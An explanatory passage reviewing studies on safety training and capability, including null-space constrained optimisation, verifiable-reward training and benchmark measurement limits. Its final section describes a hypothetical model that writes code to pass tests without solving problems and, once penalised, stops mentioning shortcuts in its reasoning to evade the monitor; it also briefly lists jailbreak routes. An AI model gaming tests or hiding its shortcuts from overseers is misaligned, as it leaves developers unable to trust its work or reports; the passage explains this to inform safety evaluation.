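Suppose one small part of a network receives two numbers and outputs their weighted sum. If the second number is always zero for ordinary text, training can change the second weight without changing the output for ordinary text. The change will still alter the output for a harmful prompt whose second number isn't zero. NSPO looks for such unused directions in a real network, where each layer receives thousands of numbers.

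Let W be the weights of a layer, and let the columns of K be the inputs that the layer receives from ordinary text. An update Δ has no effect on those inputs if ΔK = 0, because then

(W + Δ)K = WK

The updates with this property form the null space of K. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the directions that those inputs hardly use.
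3. Train the model on safety prompts, with a reward from Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.
4. Before each update, remove every part of it that lies outside the unused directions.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind never makes the safety objective worse. The proof that ordinary abilities survive is exact only for the recorded inputs, and only if the directions treated as unused are completely unused. In practice they rarely are, so the method also accepts directions that are slightly used.

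The researchers tested NSPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using seven benchmarks for safety and seven for general ability. The next table shows some of the results for Qwen.

| Training | Harmful: HarmBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench | Correct: GSM8K | Correct: MATH | Win rate: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 44.6% | 57.0% |
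| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 76.0% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

*Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions. From Niu and colleagues.*

W-DOOR, another safety method, made Qwen about as safe as NSPO did, but halved its MATH score. BFPO kept Qwen's abilities but made it only slightly safer. NSPO did well on both safety and ability. It used 11,000 safety examples, which was 40% of the data the other methods had, and the only ordinary questions it used were those that defined the protected directions. Results for Llama were similar. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval.

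Safe RLHF did badly in this comparison, but the test may not suit it. Dai and colleagues started from a model that gave harmful answers half the time, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already fairly safe. Safe RLHF training probably damaged the model more generally. Over-refusal doesn't explain the low AlpacaEval score, because a model that refuses too much wouldn't give more than twice as many harmful answers on HarmBench.

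NSPO reduces the trade-off without removing it. When Niu and colleagues used a larger amount of ordinary text to define the protected directions, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe. Allowing updates in more heavily used directions had the opposite effect. Training without any protection made the models safe but less capable, and the standard penalty for moving away from the original model preserved their abilities but left them much less safe.

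NSPO also reverses the usual constrained problem. Niu and colleagues minimise harm and cap the loss of performance, so their method doesn't guarantee any level of safety. After training, Qwen still gave harmful answers to about one in five prompts on SORRY-Bench.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) study the trade-off from the other direction, asking whether training for capability makes a model less safe. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training objective also includes a penalty, multiplied by a coefficient β, for diverging from the original model.

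Their theory treats each response as following one of a finite number of paths. A path r has a probability g(r) of success and a probability s(r) of being safe. The best policy under this objective gives each path a probability proportional to

original probability of r × w(r), where w(r) = e^(g(r)/β)

so paths that tend to succeed become more likely. The resulting change in the average safety of responses to a prompt is

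covariance of s and w / average of w

with both quantities calculated under the original model. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If successful paths tend to be less safe, safety falls.

Cho and colleagues also give a bound for the worst case, but it guarantees little at the settings they used. They set β to 0.001 for their larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails. With β that small, the best policy uses only successful paths, and the bound becomes √(1/q − 1), where q is the original success rate. If q is 0.9, the share of safe responses could change by up to 33 percentage points. If q is 0.5 or less, the bound doesn't limit the change at all.

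A more basic gap is that the theory optimises the policy for each prompt separately, which implies that training on maths changes only the answers to maths questions. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind can change how it responds to another. Huang and colleagues observed this when training a model to refuse harmful questions lowered its maths scores. The case for verifiable rewards therefore rests mainly on experiments.

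Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts: hate speech (178 prompts), controversial topics (40), physical safety (100), harmful questions (100) and a sample from BeaverTails (1,000). The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 25 after supervised training on worked solutions.

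The results behind the 3-point average varied between models. On the BeaverTails prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose in four models but fell sharply in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that originally gave harmful answers 63% of the time. The largest rise, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in the 32-billion-parameter model and was nearly four times the standard error of the difference.

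That model also learned very little. Its MATH500 score rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, and on AIME24 it solved one more problem out of 30. The two supervised models from the same starting point scored above 91% on MATH500 and above 50% on AIME24. Verifiable rewards may have done less harm partly because they changed the model less.

The best support for the method comes from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training with verifiable rewards raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. Large gains in reasoning don't have to make a model much more harmful. But Qwen2.5-7B was not very safe to begin with, and its rate of harmful answers to the prompts about physical safety rose from 45% to 55%.

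### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The three studies train different models in a different order, so their results can all be true.

| Study | Starting point | Training tested | Model size | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning models with many harmful answers | Supervised safety training | 32 billion | Much safer with DirectRefusal, much worse at reasoning |
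| Niu and colleagues | Fairly safe chat models | Safety training by reinforcement learning, with protected directions | 7 and 8 billion | Safer, with similar abilities |
| Cho and colleagues | Base, maths and chat models | Maths and coding by reinforcement learning | 7 and 32 billion | Similar safety on average, with small to large gains in reasoning |

Huang and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to 60% of prompts, so they had to change its behaviour a great deal. Niu and colleagues needed a smaller change, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 14% of HarmBench prompts before they started. They didn't test NSPO on a model that writes long chains of thought, and Cho and colleagues didn't test safety training. None of the three studies applied NSPO to s1.1-32B with the DirectRefusal data, which would be the obvious experiment.

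The measures differ as well. Huang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both tested s1.1-32B on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, but with different automatic judges and instructions. The first group found harmful answers to 60% of the prompts, and the second to 50%. On AIME24, the same model scored 40% in one study and 53% in the other. These gaps are larger than the 7-point loss from SafeChain and the 3-point change in safety from verifiable rewards. Comparisons within each study are still informative because each study used one judge throughout, but a rate from one study can't serve as a safety limit in another.

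Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models. It also finds that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, may make models less safe. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that the loss of safety came from supervised training on worked solutions. The models that Huang and colleagues studied had all learned to reason in that way.

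The comparison also shows why a low rate of harmful answers on a fixed list of prompts doesn't guarantee safety. People get harmful answers from current models mainly through role-play, instructions hidden in other text and automated searches for effective wording, and they keep trying until something works. The five prompt sets in the study by Cho and colleagues don't adapt to the model, so they can't show how well it would resist such attempts.

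Even for ordinary requests, these tests can't rule out a low rate of harmful answers. By the rule of three, a model that gave no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts could still give them to 0.3% of similar prompts. At a million such requests a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers daily.

### How a penalty can hide a problem

Training can also improve a measure without improving the behaviour it is meant to track. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40% of programming tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning on 30% of tasks and omits it on the other 10%. The developer checks the reasoning for shortcuts and penalises each one found. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If mentioned shortcuts fall to 5% of tasks and unmentioned ones rise to 35%,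 the measured rate drops by five-sixths while the true rate stays at 40%.

A cost budget based on that measure would reward the concealment. A release test would miss what was concealed, and so would a filter that looked for shortcuts in the reasoning. Fresh test data wouldn't help, because the error is in the measure, not the sample.
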